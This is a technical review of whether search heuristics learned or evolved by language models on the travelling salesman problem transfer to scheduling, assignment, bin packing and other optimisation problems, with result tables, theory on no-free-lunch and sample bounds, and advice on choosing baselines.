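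The same operator can have very different effects in different domains, though. Suppose it reverses a stretch of 20 entries in a list of 100. In TSP, this replaces only two of the tour's 100 links, which is why 2-opt, which uses this move, works so well there. In quadratic assignment, it moves 20 facilities and can change how much 1,790 of the 4,950 facility pairs contribute to the objective. An operator that is useful in one domain may therefore be useless in another.

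### The three stored layers

GEAKG's first layer is a map of which types of operator may follow which. It has 11 types, called roles. Four build a solution, four improve it, and three disturb it to escape a dead end. People wrote this list in about two hours from general knowledge of search methods, along with rules such as not rebuilding from scratch right after a disturbance. A language model then chose the permitted transitions within these rules, 38 in a typical run.

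The second layer contains the operators as code. Each role starts with a basic operator, such as a swap, and the language model writes variants of it. GEAKG keeps the variants that run correctly.

The third layer gives each transition a weight, learned by ant colony optimisation. In every round, ten random walks through the map produce ten sequences of operators. GEAKG runs each sequence on a set of TSP maps and calculates its average gap. It then updates the weight τ of every transition:

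new τ = 0.9 × τ + Δ,

where Δ is positive for transitions in the best sequence and zero for all others. A weight of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after ten rounds without reinforcement. Limits of 0.001 and 1 stop any transition from disappearing or taking over completely.

The three layers together form a snapshot of a few kilobytes, which stays frozen while GEAKG works on a new problem. GEAKG builds a solution and applies improving operators, moving to stronger ones when progress stops. If those fail too, it disturbs the solution, and after several failed disturbances it starts again. Within each phase, it picks operators with probability proportional to their learned weights.

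### Job-shop scheduling: a lead that grows with size

The main baseline was iterated local search, a classical method that swaps two entries whenever this improves the solution. When no swap helps, it makes a few random swaps and continues. It used standard settings with no tuning for scheduling. Both methods had 30 seconds per instance, and the table shows the time at which the last job finished, averaged over eight runs.

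| Instance | Operations | GEAKG | Iterated local search | GEAKG's difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft06 | 36 | 60 | 57 | +5.3 |
| la01 | 50 | 747 | 682 | +9.5 |
| la06 | 75 | 1,023 | 1,007 | +1.6 |
| ft10 | 100 | 1,348 | 1,350 | −0.1 |
| ft20 | 100 | 1,633 | 1,416 | +15.3 |
| la16 | 100 | 1,199 | 1,286 | −6.8 |
| abz5 | 100 | 1,485 | 1,675 | −11.3 |
| la21 | 150 | 1,486 | 1,917 | −22.5 |
| la26 | 200 | 1,881 | 2,801 | −32.8 |
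| la36 | 225 | 1,976 | 2,968 | −33.4 |
| la40 | 225 | 2,005 | 3,043 | −34.1 |
| la31 | 300 | 2,479 | 4,312 | −42.5 |
| abz7 | 300 | 1,149 | 2,210 | −48.0 |
| abz9 | 300 | 1,164 | 2,160 | −46.1 |

GEAKG won on 10 of the 14 instances, which would not be statistically significant on its own. The pattern by size is much clearer, as it won three of the seven instances with up to 100 operations and all seven of the larger ones. Its lead on the larger instances held in checks where iterated local search had the same budget and where it had five times as much.

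Iterated local search probably did badly because it ran out of time. A list of 300 operations has 44,850 possible swaps, and testing each one means working out a new schedule. In the paper's first version, which allowed 60 seconds, iterated local search got the same result in all 15 runs on two of the four largest instances. Its random swaps should have made the runs differ, so it may never have reached them. GEAKG's larger moves and restarts are a real advantage when time is this short, but here they were compared with a method that had probably barely started.

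### Losses on assignment and linear ordering

On quadratic assignment, iterated local search beat the GEAKG snapshot on all eight instances in the main comparison, with an average gap of 2.4 per cent against 13.3 per cent. GEAKG also did not beat iterated local search on linear ordering. Iterated local search remained ahead in both domains even with one fifth of GEAKG's budget.

These results fit the explanation based on computing time. With 50 facilities, the largest size in this comparison, there are only 1,225 possible swaps, and a program can update each swap's effect on the objective without recalculating the whole assignment. An ordinary local search therefore has enough time to work well, and borrowed operators add little.

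The result might be different for larger assignments. GEAKG won on instances with 150 and 256 facilities in an earlier test that used a different evaluation protocol, with gaps of 7.1 and 3.7 per cent against 13.8 and 17.2 per cent. The safest reading is that the snapshot helps when there is too little time for a basic search, whatever the problem's domain.

### The learned weights did not carry over

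Chacón Sartori and colleagues also ran the snapshot with uniform weights in place of the learned ones. This keeps the map and the operators but removes what ant colony optimisation learned about which transitions work well on TSP.

| Quadratic assignment instance | Facilities | Iterated local search, gap (%) | Uniform weights, gap (%) | Learned weights, gap (%) | Learned minus uniform (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
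| nug12 | 12 | 0.00 | 3.04 | 3.32 | +0.28 |
| nug20 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.14 | 2.61 | −1.53 |
| nug30 | 30 | 0.47 | 2.89 | 2.33 | −0.56 |
| chr15a | 15 | 0.32 | 17.73 | 17.77 | +0.04 |
| chr20a | 20 | 7.41 | 25.24 | 24.62 | −0.62 |
| chr25a | 25 | 6.24 | 45.69 | 47.54 | +1.85 |
| tai20a | 20 | 1.27 | 4.89 | 3.73 | −1.16 |
| tai50a | 50 | 3.05 | 3.95 | 4.27 | +0.32 |

The learned weights did better on four instances and worse on the other four. The two cross-domain tests of learned against uniform weights gave p-values of 0.71 and 0.64, the second for quadratic assignment. Differences this large would be common even if the weights had no effect.

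Eight instances are too few to rule out a small benefit, but they limit how large it could plausibly be. Uniform weights are the natural baseline, with an average gap of 13.4 per cent. If iterated local search stands in for a specialist, the learned weights recover (13.4 − 13.3) / (13.4 − 2.4) of its improvement over uniform weights, or about 0.01 to 0.02 depending on rounding. A true specialist would probably have a smaller gap, which would make the fraction smaller.

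Learned weights did transfer in an easier setting. Chacón Sartori and colleagues built a second GEAKG for neural architecture search, the task of choosing a neural network's design. For each of 70 pairs of data sets, they learned weights on one data set and used them on the other. The snapshot beat random search with the same operators on all 70 pairs. So learned weights for the order of operators can remain useful when the data changes within one problem, but there is no sign that they remain useful when the problem changes from tours to schedules or assignments.

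With uniform weights, TSP can influence the snapshot only through the operators and the map that the language model produced. People supplied the roles, which apply to almost any search problem. It is therefore unclear how much TSP contributed to the job-shop result, if at all. A snapshot developed on linear ordering might do just as well on job-shop scheduling, and so might the basic operators without the language model's variants.

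The quality of the operators affects results on TSP itself. On a 442-city map, GEAKG had a gap of 3.4 per cent when GPT-5.2 wrote the operators and 14.4 per cent when the weaker GPT-4o mini did. This suggests that better operators would improve a transferred snapshot more than better weights would.

### How good were the winning schedules?

GEAKG's schedule for abz7 takes 1,149 time units, 75 per cent longer than the best known schedule, which takes 656. On abz9 the gap is 72 per cent. The only methods in the comparison that were designed or trained for scheduling were two simple rules, which did even worse.

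*Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (Ariño Fernández, 2025) lists results for dispatchers, which move forward through time and choose the next operation for each free machine. Learned dispatchers, simple rules and even random choices all produced schedules of 754 to 849 time units for abz7 and 779 to 899 for abz9. GEAKG's schedule for abz7 is at least 35 per cent longer than any of these, despite 30 seconds of search.

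The simple rules in the GEAKG comparison also perform far worse than their standard versions. One of them, shortest processing time, which gives priority to the shortest operation, had a gap of 511 per cent on abz7 in the GEAKG tests. *Attention-based Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports an average gap of 33 per cent for the same rule on the three larger instances of the abz family, and 18 per cent for a network trained on scheduling. On a standard instance with 50 jobs and 15 machines, the rule has a gap of 55 per cent in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and 650 per cent in the first version of the GEAKG paper.

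The likely cause is the decoder, the code that turns a priority list into a timetable. Suppose job 1 needs machine A for five hours and then machine B for one, while job 2 needs B for four hours and then A for three. A priority list that sorts these steps from shortest to longest is job 1 on B, job 2 on A, job 2 on B, job 1 on A.

A dispatcher considers only operations that can start now. It begins with job 1 on A and job 2 on B, and finishes both jobs after eight hours, the shortest time possible. A cruder decoder follows the list in order. To place job 1 on B, it must first place job 1 on A, so it schedules the whole of job 1 and then adds job 2 at the end of each machine's queue. Job 2 cannot start until hour 6, and the schedule takes 13 hours, more than 60 per cent longer than the dispatcher's schedule from the same priorities.

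GEAKG's decoder may not work in exactly this way, but if it is similarly wasteful, the experiment measures which search method performs better with a poor encoding of the problem. A better decoder would probably give both methods much better schedules from the start, and GEAKG's advantage might shrink or disappear.

The first version of the GEAKG paper reported much smaller gaps, such as 7.9 per cent on ft10, where the later version reports 44.9 per cent. The later results use a shorter time limit and what Chacón Sartori and colleagues call "precedence-aware evaluation". The name suggests that the earlier scoring did not fully enforce the order of operations within each job, so the later figures are the ones to use.

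### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem, often summarised as "all search algorithms are equally good on average over all possible problems", doesn't rule out useful general heuristics. The theorem is true under its assumptions, but those assumptions exclude most problems that people want to solve.

Suppose there are three possible plans, a, b and c, where one has cost 0 and the other two have cost 1. This gives three problems, one for each plan that could have cost 0. The table shows how many plans each of two search orders tests before finding the plan with cost 0.

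| Good plan | Order a, b, c | Order c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The averages are equal, and no other order can beat them, because a failed test gives no information about which of the remaining plans is better. If plan c is never the good one, the first order needs 1.5 tests on average and the second needs 2.5, so removing a single problem makes one algorithm better than the other.

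The general version concerns a set F of cost functions, each of which assigns a cost to every solution. F is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's costs among the solutions always gives a function in F. The three problems above form a closed set, but the first two alone do not. Igel and Toussaint state in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that F is closed under permutation if and only if, for any score k, any two algorithms get score k on the same number of functions in F.

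This statement assumes that the sets of solutions and costs are finite, that the algorithms learn about a problem only by testing solutions, and that they never test the same solution twice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, add that every function in F must be equally likely. Real search methods often retest solutions, which breaks the theorem's conditions, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out. In the example, testing plan a twice before moving on raises the average number of tests from 2 to 2.67.

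Sets of cost functions that are closed under permutation are extremely rare. With eight solutions and two possible costs, only 511 out of about 10⁷⁷ sets have this property. But this count is weak evidence about practical problems, because nobody draws those at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint therefore give a second argument, based on how much the cost can change between neighbouring solutions.

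TSP shows how this argument works. Swapping two cities replaces at most four links, so on a map in a unit square it changes the tour's length by less than 6. For 1,000 random cities, the best tour is about 23 long and a random one about 520. If the set of TSP cost functions were closed under permutation, there would have to be a map on which a tour of length 23 is one swap away from a tour of length 520. No such map exists, so the theorem does not apply to TSP.

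Job-shop scheduling and quadratic assignment also have structure that a search can use. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a condition under which local search beats blind search, even though no local search can do so over all permutations of a function. But even when the theorem doesn't apply to either of two domains, the same algorithm may not do well in both. It may exploit structure in TSP that the other domain lacks, such as the fact that reversing a stretch of a tour changes only two links. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out transfer from TSP to scheduling, but it gives no reason to expect it.

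### Guarantees stop at the training distribution

Learning theory offers positive guarantees for choosing algorithms from data. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, start with a fixed problem, an unknown distribution of instances and a set of candidate algorithms. The learner runs all candidates on m sample instances and picks the one with the best average. Their result gives the number of samples that makes this choice reliable:

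m ≥ c × (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ)).

Here H is the largest possible cost, c is a constant, and d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how varied the candidates' behaviour can be. For a finite set of algorithms, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen algorithm's expected cost is within 2ε of the best candidate's.

With 1,024 candidates, performance measured from 0 to 1, and ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 400 × (10 + 3) = 5,200 samples, times the constant. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 400 samples before applying the constant, while halving ε quadruples the total. Gupta and Roughgarden show that d is also small for many infinite families of greedy and local search heuristics, so choosing among a very large number of simple rules can be safe.

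The guarantee holds for any distribution of instances, as long as future instances come from the same distribution as the training instances. Suppose rule 1 scores 0.1 on small maps and 0.4 on large ones, while rule 2 scores 0.2 on both, and lower scores are better. A learner trained on small maps will choose rule 1, and a million more small maps will only strengthen the evidence for that choice. The guarantee doesn't cover rule 1's performance on large maps, let alone on factory schedules, which are a different problem.

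One way to extend the guarantee is to define the "fixed problem" more broadly. Mixed-integer programming includes both TSP and job-shop scheduling, so a learner could treat each class of problems as one sample. The guarantee would then cover new classes drawn in the same way as the training classes. The branching experiment with 579 generated training classes has a similar set-up, although it was not designed to satisfy the bound. GEAKG's snapshot comes from a single source problem, so by this count m is 1, however many TSP maps were used in training.

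## Do language models trained to design heuristics carry the skill to new domains?

Training a language model to write heuristics for TSP and vehicle routing also makes it better at writing them for orienteering, and probably for knapsack, as long as it can test its drafts on the new problem. Its bin-packing heuristics beat the standard hand-written one but lost to a neural network trained on bin packing. Finished heuristics mostly still work well on larger instances of the same problem, but some lose their whole advantage when other features of the instances change.

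In the GEAKG experiments, a language model wrote the operators, and better operators seemed to matter more than the weights learned on TSP. So the ability to write good code may be more worth transferring than anything a search learns about one problem. The code rarely transfers. A TSP program takes the current city and a table of distances as input, so it can't run on bin packing, where the inputs are an item and the free space in each bin. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state in *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* that neither their method nor any of its competitors carries a heuristic to a completely different problem. But a language model can use feedback from a design set to write a new program for the new problem.

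### How a language model evolves a program

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started this line of work with FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. People write most of the solver and leave one function open, such as the one that scores the possible next moves. A language model then rewrites that function over many rounds:

1. The system picks some of the best programs so far and puts them in the prompt.
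2. The language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version on the design set and records its score, or the error if it crashes.
4. The system keeps the program if it scores well enough.

EoH, also from 2024, stores a short description of each program's idea next to the code and uses four kinds of request to have the language model combine or modify programs. ReEvo adds a step in which the model explains why one program did better than another. The language model's weights stay fixed in all three systems.

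In online bin packing, the open function scores the bins for each arriving item. The classical rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. Suppose each bin holds 10 units, an item of size 5 arrives, and two bins have 6 and 9 units free. Best fit chooses the bin with 6 units free and leaves a gap of 1 unit. If every item is at least 3 units, no later item can fill that gap. A rule evolved on such items can avoid gaps of 1 or 2 units by using the emptier bin. But the threshold of 3 comes from the design set and would be wrong for smaller items.

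### Do finished programs work outside their design set?

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to evolve bin-packing rules on lists of 1,000 and 5,000 items, then tested them on other list lengths and bin capacities. They report a design capacity of 1,000, which is probably a misprint for 100, the capacity used in a related experiment. Either way, capacities of 200 to 500 differ from the design capacity. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound (the total size of the items divided by the capacity). Figures for evolved rules are the best of three runs. HSEvo is a later evolutionary system.

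| Capacity | Items | Best fit (%) | FunSearch (%) | EoH (%) | HSEvo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.62 | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.03 | 2.01 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

HSEvo's rule is much better than best fit at capacity 100, but its results match best fit's to three decimal places in all twelve tests at larger capacities. The parts of the rule that differ from best fit apparently stop affecting where items are placed when the bins are bigger. ReEvo's rule behaves almost the same way.

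EoH's rule transfers only to long lists. At capacity 300, its gap falls almost tenfold when the list becomes ten times longer, so the number of wasted bins hardly changes, while best fit wastes more bins as the list grows. But on 1,000 items at capacity 500, EoH's rule does worse than best fit, which someone who tested it only on long lists would miss.

On TSP, evolved programs start with much larger gaps than neural networks, but their gaps grow less on larger maps. Xu and colleagues used GPT-6-Luna to evolve programs on 50-city maps, and the average gap rose from 9.5 per cent at 50 cities to 13.2 per cent at 500. At 500 cities, the gap is about twice as large for the nearest-neighbour rule and larger still for the neural network POMO. The evolved programs are far from simple rules, however, and took an average of 80 seconds per map at 500 cities.

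Results are similar in job-shop scheduling. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) evolved dispatching rules on instances with 20 jobs and 20 machines. The table compares the time at which the last job finished under EoH's rules and under the best hand-written rule tested.

| Test instances (jobs × machines) | Hand-written rule | EoH | Reduction (%) |
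|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 × 20 | 1,946 | 1,822 | 6.4 |
| Random, 30 × 20 | 2,454 | 2,297 | 6.4 |
| Random, 50 × 20 | 3,468 | 3,274 | 5.6 |
| Taillard, 20 × 20 | 2,015 | 1,923 | 4.6 |
| Taillard, 30 × 20 | 2,566 | 2,410 | 6.1 |

Most of the advantage survives. Taillard's instances, a standard public benchmark, are also random, so these tests probably change little besides size.

Chen and colleagues' own method shows the language model where a draft's choices differ from those of a trained neural network. Its schedules finished slightly earlier than EoH's, at 1,914 on the smaller Taillard instances. On vehicle routing, a network called LEHD helped to guide the design of one program. On random instances with 200 customers, the program's routes were 24 per cent longer than LKH's, while LEHD's were only 2.4 per cent longer. On a public collection of 192 benchmark instances, the program did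 better than LEHD, at 14.5 per cent compared with 17.5 per cent.

Flow-shop scheduling is the clearest case where better results on the design distribution did not carry over. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models in several evolutionary systems. In their own system, also called SimpleEvol, the model revises one program at a time in a loop and periodically summarises what it has tried. Each search generated up to 820 programs. On TSP, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5-mini in SimpleEvol cut the average gap from 13.9 to 6.9 per cent.

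For flow-shop scheduling, the program controls how a local search changes its objective and which jobs it disturbs when it gets stuck. Stronger models generally wrote better programs for new synthetic instances from the design distribution. On Taillard's flow-shop instances, which have different numbers of jobs and machines, the trend reversed in all four systems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be better at exploiting regularities in the synthetic instances that are absent from Taillard's.

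It is safer to conclude that a stronger model gave no clear benefit on Taillard than that it did harm. With SimpleEvol, eight of the ten models had Taillard gaps between 0.24 and 0.31 per cent. The other two, both versions of Qwen3-235B, had gaps of 0.60 and 1.12 per cent and account for much of the downward trend. The results table may also contain an error. For both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, FunSearch and EoH have Taillard scores that agree to seven digits, although their scores on synthetic instances differ. SimpleEvol was still the best method on Taillard with eight of the ten models.

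Other evidence also suggests that programs can fit the design set too closely. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran searches that scored only half of their candidate programs and kept the rest as unscored ideas. These searches progressed more slowly on the design set, but in the version that searches over written ideas, the final programs did better on TSPLIB, where the gap on maps of 200 to 500 cities fell from 1.48 to 1.25 per cent. The effect was less consistent when the search worked directly on code.

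### Training the model that writes the programs

All these systems use a general-purpose language model and start each problem from scratch. In *AHD Agent*, Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to design heuristics. The model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than competing models.

Each session starts with a description of the problem and usually a simple heuristic. At every turn, the model can submit a program for scoring on the design set, use a tool or finish. One tool describes the design instances, such as how clustered the cities are. Another measures how much a draft differs in structure from earlier ones. The reward depends only on the last program:

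- −2 if the answer contains no code
- −1.5 if the program crashes or breaks a constraint
- otherwise, its improvement over a baseline heuristic on the design set

Training made the choices from higher-reward sessions more likely. It used the travelling salesman problem and vehicle routing, each with both step-by-step construction and ant colony optimisation solvers.

Ant colony optimisation, which GEAKG used to weight its transitions, here builds the solutions themselves. Links from good solutions receive more "pheromone". In simplified form, the probability that an artificial ant goes from city i to city j is proportional to

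pheromone(i, j) × score(i, j).

The language model writes the function that computes the scores. The usual score for TSP is 1 divided by the distance. With this score and equal pheromone everywhere, an ant at A in the five-city example has a 30 per cent chance of going to B next, 28 per cent for C, 24 per cent for E and 18 per cent for D. The best tour links A to E and D, so a better function would raise the scores of those two links. For knapsack, a natural score is an item's value divided by its weight.

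### Orienteering, knapsack and bin packing

Lv and colleagues tested the trained model on three problems absent from this training, all with ant colony optimisation. They compared it with two methods that train on the target problem. DeepACO trains a neural network to produce the scores. CALM starts from the same Qwen3-4B model and trains it while evolving programs for the target problem, using 150 program tests. The table also includes EoH with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model not specifically trained to design heuristics. The gaps are averages over three instance sizes.

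| Method | Program tests on the target | Orienteering (%) | Knapsack (%) | Bin packing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hand-written scores | – | 28.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepACO | – | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| CALM | 150 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| EoH with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| AHD Agent, short session | 12 to 14 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| AHD Agent, long session | 100 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

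(The knapsack problem here has several capacity limits.)

With 100 program tests, AHD Agent beats DeepACO at every size of orienteering and knapsack. On bin packing, it closes most of the gap between the standard scores and DeepACO's but remains well behind DeepACO. It also does little better there than EoH using a larger model without the special training, so bin packing is only weak evidence that the training helped.

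AHD Agent and CALM use the same base model. AHD Agent outperforms CALM on all three problems, even though CALM trains on the target problem and tests more programs. But CALM is not always a strong specialist, since it does worse than the standard scores on bin packing.

The best evidence that the training itself transfers comes from varying the number of training domains. As Lv and colleagues added domains, the average gap on orienteering fell from 24.5 to 8.9 per cent. Every training run had the same 500 steps, so a broader mixture did not mean longer training. The 24.5 per cent figure seems to be the model's gap before any of this training, which would make it the floor. With DeepACO as the specialist, the recovered fraction would then be (24.5 − 8.9) / (24.5 − 9.8) = 1.06. Lv and colleagues give no such floor for knapsack or bin packing, where one would be useful because both problems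 probably appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining text.

Some of the transferred skill may be a basic habit of continuing to test and revise programs, which would help on any problem. During training, the number of turns per session rose and then levelled off at about 30. GPT-4o in the same set-up submitted only about seven programs for orienteering and reached an average gap of 25.8 per cent, close to that of the standard scores.

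The model was also trained to write scores for ant colony optimisation, and all three new problems use that solver. Orienteering is close to TSP as well. A stricter test would combine a new problem with a new solver, such as having the model write dispatching rules for a job shop.

### A test outside combinatorial optimisation

Bayesian optimisation comes closer to such a test. It is a method for finding the best setting of some continuous quantities when each trial takes a lot of time or money, and in this version the amount varies between trials. The next setting to try is chosen using a formula called an acquisition function. The model designed acquisition functions using two mathematical test functions. Lv and colleagues then measured the gap between the results and the known optimum on those two functions and ten others.

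AHD Agent's average gap was 1.79 per cent, compared with 2.92 per cent for the best hand-written formula, 3.72 per cent for the best evolutionary system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 7.86 per cent for CALM. It tested only about 14 programs.

Most of AHD Agent's lead over the hand-written formulas comes from one test function, Powell, where its gap was 7 per cent and the formulas' gaps were between 15 and 20 per cent. Much of the rest comes from Rastrigin, one of the two functions in the design set. Over the nine held-out functions other than Powell, the average gap is 1.10 per cent for AHD Agent and 1.14 per cent for expected improvement, a standard acquisition function. Over all ten, AHD Agent wins four, loses four and ties two. The model can therefore write competitive programs for a very different kind of task, but this test does not show that they are generally better than the standard formula.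 There is no result for Qwen3-4B without the special training, so it is unclear how much training on routing contributed.

### Can a search policy learned on one problem guide another?

In Dream-COP, the part that transfers is the policy for choosing which draft to revise next. It uses the drafts' scores, their branches and the remaining budget, which exist for every problem. For a similar reason, Zarpellon and colleagues based their branching rule on a description of the search instead of the problem.

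Xu and colleagues learn the policy by replaying old searches. The first round follows a fixed plan of six branches with four revisions each. The system stores every draft and its score. The language model then writes several candidate policies, and the system runs each one on the stored drafts, revealing a score only when the policy asks for that draft. This requires no new programs. A policy's reward is

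the average of the five best scores it revealed − λ × the number of steps.

Suppose one stored branch has scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, and another has 0.68, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.81. A policy that reveals every draft takes eight steps, and its five best scores average 0.756. A policy that abandons the weaker branch after two drafts takes six steps and averages 0.754. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per step, the shorter search scores higher, at 0.694 compared with 0.676. The default λ is much smaller, so the total depends mainly on quality. The best policy runs the next real round, which adds more drafts for replay. Replay can't show what would have happened if a branch had been extended beyond its last stored draft.

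For the transfer test, Xu and colleagues froze the final policy from one problem and used it to guide a new search on another. The table compares the frozen policy with the fixed plan and with a policy learned during the search on the target problem. Bin packing and flow-shop results are gaps in per cent, and TSP results are average tour lengths.

| Transfer | Fixed plan | Learned on target | Transferred | Recovered fraction |
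|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP to online bin packing | 2.11 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Online bin packing to flow shop | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.70 |
| Flow shop to TSP | 9.45 | 8.96 | 8.99 | 0.95 |

The transferred policy beat the fixed plan in all three transfer directions and needed 25 to 64 per cent fewer drafts. When transferred from TSP to bin packing, it also beat the policy learned on bin packing itself, with 86 drafts instead of 138. Xu and colleagues suggest that the transferred policy can guide the search from the first round, whereas a policy learned on the target has to collect experience first.

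Each direction has only one paired run, and a language model can write very different programs from one run to the next, so the advantage of 1.06 over 1.20 per cent could easily disappear in a repeat. The agreement among three directions is more convincing evidence, but only for the claim that transfer beats a rigid plan.

A flexible policy might beat the fixed plan without any experience from another problem, but one related experiment suggests that flexibility alone does not guarantee this. On two-dimensional bin packing, where the items are rectangles, Xu and colleagues had the language model write policies from the same search history but skipped the replay tests. These policies did about as well as the fixed plan, while those selected by replay did better. They did not compare the transferred policy with a simple hand-written one, such as a policy that drops a branch after three failed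 revisions. If the simple policy did as well, the experience from TSP would add little.

Shi and colleagues' method also learns how to search, by having the language model rewrite the whole evolutionary procedure. They used a procedure developed on uniform 200-city maps to design heuristics for clustered maps, and those heuristics had a gap of 0.27 per cent, slightly better than ReEvo's 0.29. They doubt that a single procedure would do well on problems with very different objectives and constraints. Dream-COP's results are more encouraging, perhaps because its policy controls less of the search.

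### Reusing written knowledge from TSP

A search on TSP also produces ideas that can be put in words, such as "prefer short links, but avoid leaving isolated cities behind". Nguyen and colleagues built systems that evolve such ideas directly and write code only to test them, and they compare this with the usual approach of evolving code.

Their argument for using ideas is statistical. Many programs can express the same idea, so choosing an idea leaves less room to fit accidents of the design set. They scale costs to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that each search finds the best candidate on n design instances. The expected excess cost over the best possible program is then at most

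√(I(code) / 2n) when searching over code, and
δ + √(I(idea) / 2n) when searching over ideas.

The quantity I measures how much information the chosen code or idea contains about the design instances. The distortion δ is the largest loss from replacing a program with the standard implementation of its idea. With 64 instances, I(code) = 8 and I(idea) = 2, the bound is 0.25 for code and δ + 0.125 for ideas, so ideas have the better bound if δ is below 0.125. Like other guarantees from learning theory, this one covers only new instances from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to a different problem.

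In a separate test of transfer, Nguyen and colleagues took the final program or the final written idea from a TSP search and included it in every prompt of new searches on three vehicle-routing problems. All the searches used ant colony optimisation. The gaps below are measured against the best method in the comparison at each problem size, then averaged over problems with 100, 200 and 500 customers.

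| Target | Search method | Code, from scratch (%) | Code, with TSP program (%) | Ideas, from scratch (%) | Ideas, with TSP idea (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | Evolution | 7.1 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Capacity only | Tree search | 6.4 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Open routes | Evolution | 8.9 | 14.6 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Open routes | Tree search | 7.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Length limit | Evolution | 6.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
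| Length limit | Tree search | 7.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The TSP program made the result worse in four of six cases, and the TSP idea did so in three. The idea worsened results by at most 1.4 percentage points, compared with up to 5.7 for the program. A program includes details that suit TSP, and the language model may copy them where they don't fit. Transferring an idea produced the largest improvement, on open routes with tree search, but it made evolutionary search worse on the same problem.

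Material from TSP helped in all four searches on the target problem with a length limit and hurt in all four on the one with only a capacity limit, although both problems are closely related to TSP. Apparent similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether material from one problem will help with another, and anyone reusing it should also run the search without it.

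## Which opponents should an out-of-distribution policy face, and what does each result show?

A policy working outside its training domain should face five opponents, ranging from the same system without its learned part to the best classical solver for the target problem. Each comparison tests something different, and a badly chosen opponent can reverse the conclusion. For example, DIFU-Ada uses a formula to steer a TSP-trained network towards other routing problems. On prize-collecting TSP, it loses at every size to a network trained on that problem when the network's training and test conditions match, though it covers more than four-fifths of the distance between the unguided solver and that specialist. When those conditions don't match, DIFU-Ada appears to beat the same kind of network, with an average gap of 9.70 per cent against 16.65.

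### Five opponents and their questions

| Opponent | Question | Version for a TSP network used on prize-collecting TSP |
|---|---|---|
| The floor | Did learning help? | The same solver with untrained weights |
| Search from scratch on the target | Was transfer worth it? | A simple local search written for prize-collecting TSP |
| The same architecture trained on the target | What did the shift cost? | The same network trained on prize-collecting TSP at the test size |
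| The same model after fine-tuning | Is the loss repairable? | The TSP network after more training on prize-collecting TSP |
| The best tuned classical solver | Is the policy useful? | The strongest hand-written solver for prize-collecting TSP |

The floor can be the system without its learned part, which tests whether learning helped, or the system without adaptation, which tests whether the adaptation helped. *Boosting Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Energy-guided Sampling* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a preprint version of the DIFU-Ada paper, uses unguided DIFUSCO, which keeps the TSP weights and drops the formula. Beating it shows that the formula and the extra rounds of search help. It doesn't show whether the TSP training helps, which would require a run with untrained weights.

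Search from scratch uses nothing from the transferred system, so comparing against it also shows whether the rest of that system hurts performance. GEAKG lost to iterated local search on quadratic assignment both with and without its learned weights. It was never compared with a solver trained on its target problems.

The quality of an opponent's implementation strongly affects the result. Lei and colleagues list two versions of iterated local search for prize-collecting TSP with 100 customers. The C++ version takes 56 seconds per instance and finds the best solutions in the comparison, while the Python version takes 5 seconds and has a gap of 210 per cent. A claim to have beaten iterated local search therefore means little unless we know which version was used and how long it ran.

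Comparing a policy with the same architecture trained on the target domain isolates the effect of the shift, because only the training data differ. DIFU-Ada's main opponent is a different kind of network, Kool and colleagues' attention model. On 100-city TSP, DIFUSCO has a gap of 0.23 per cent, against 4.53 per cent for the attention model with greedy decoding. A DIFUSCO trained on prize-collecting TSP might therefore beat the attention model there too, and the shift would then hurt performance more than the published comparison suggests. The comparison probably omits such a network because training it would require many solved instances.

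Fine-tuning shows whether more training can make up for the performance a policy loses on a new domain. Lin and colleagues' TSP-trained attention model, once fine-tuned, beat a network trained from scratch on prize-collecting TSP, so it fully made up the loss. Nobody has run the same test on DIFUSCO.

### The recovered fraction and when it fails

The recovered fraction puts the policy on a scale between the floor and the specialist:

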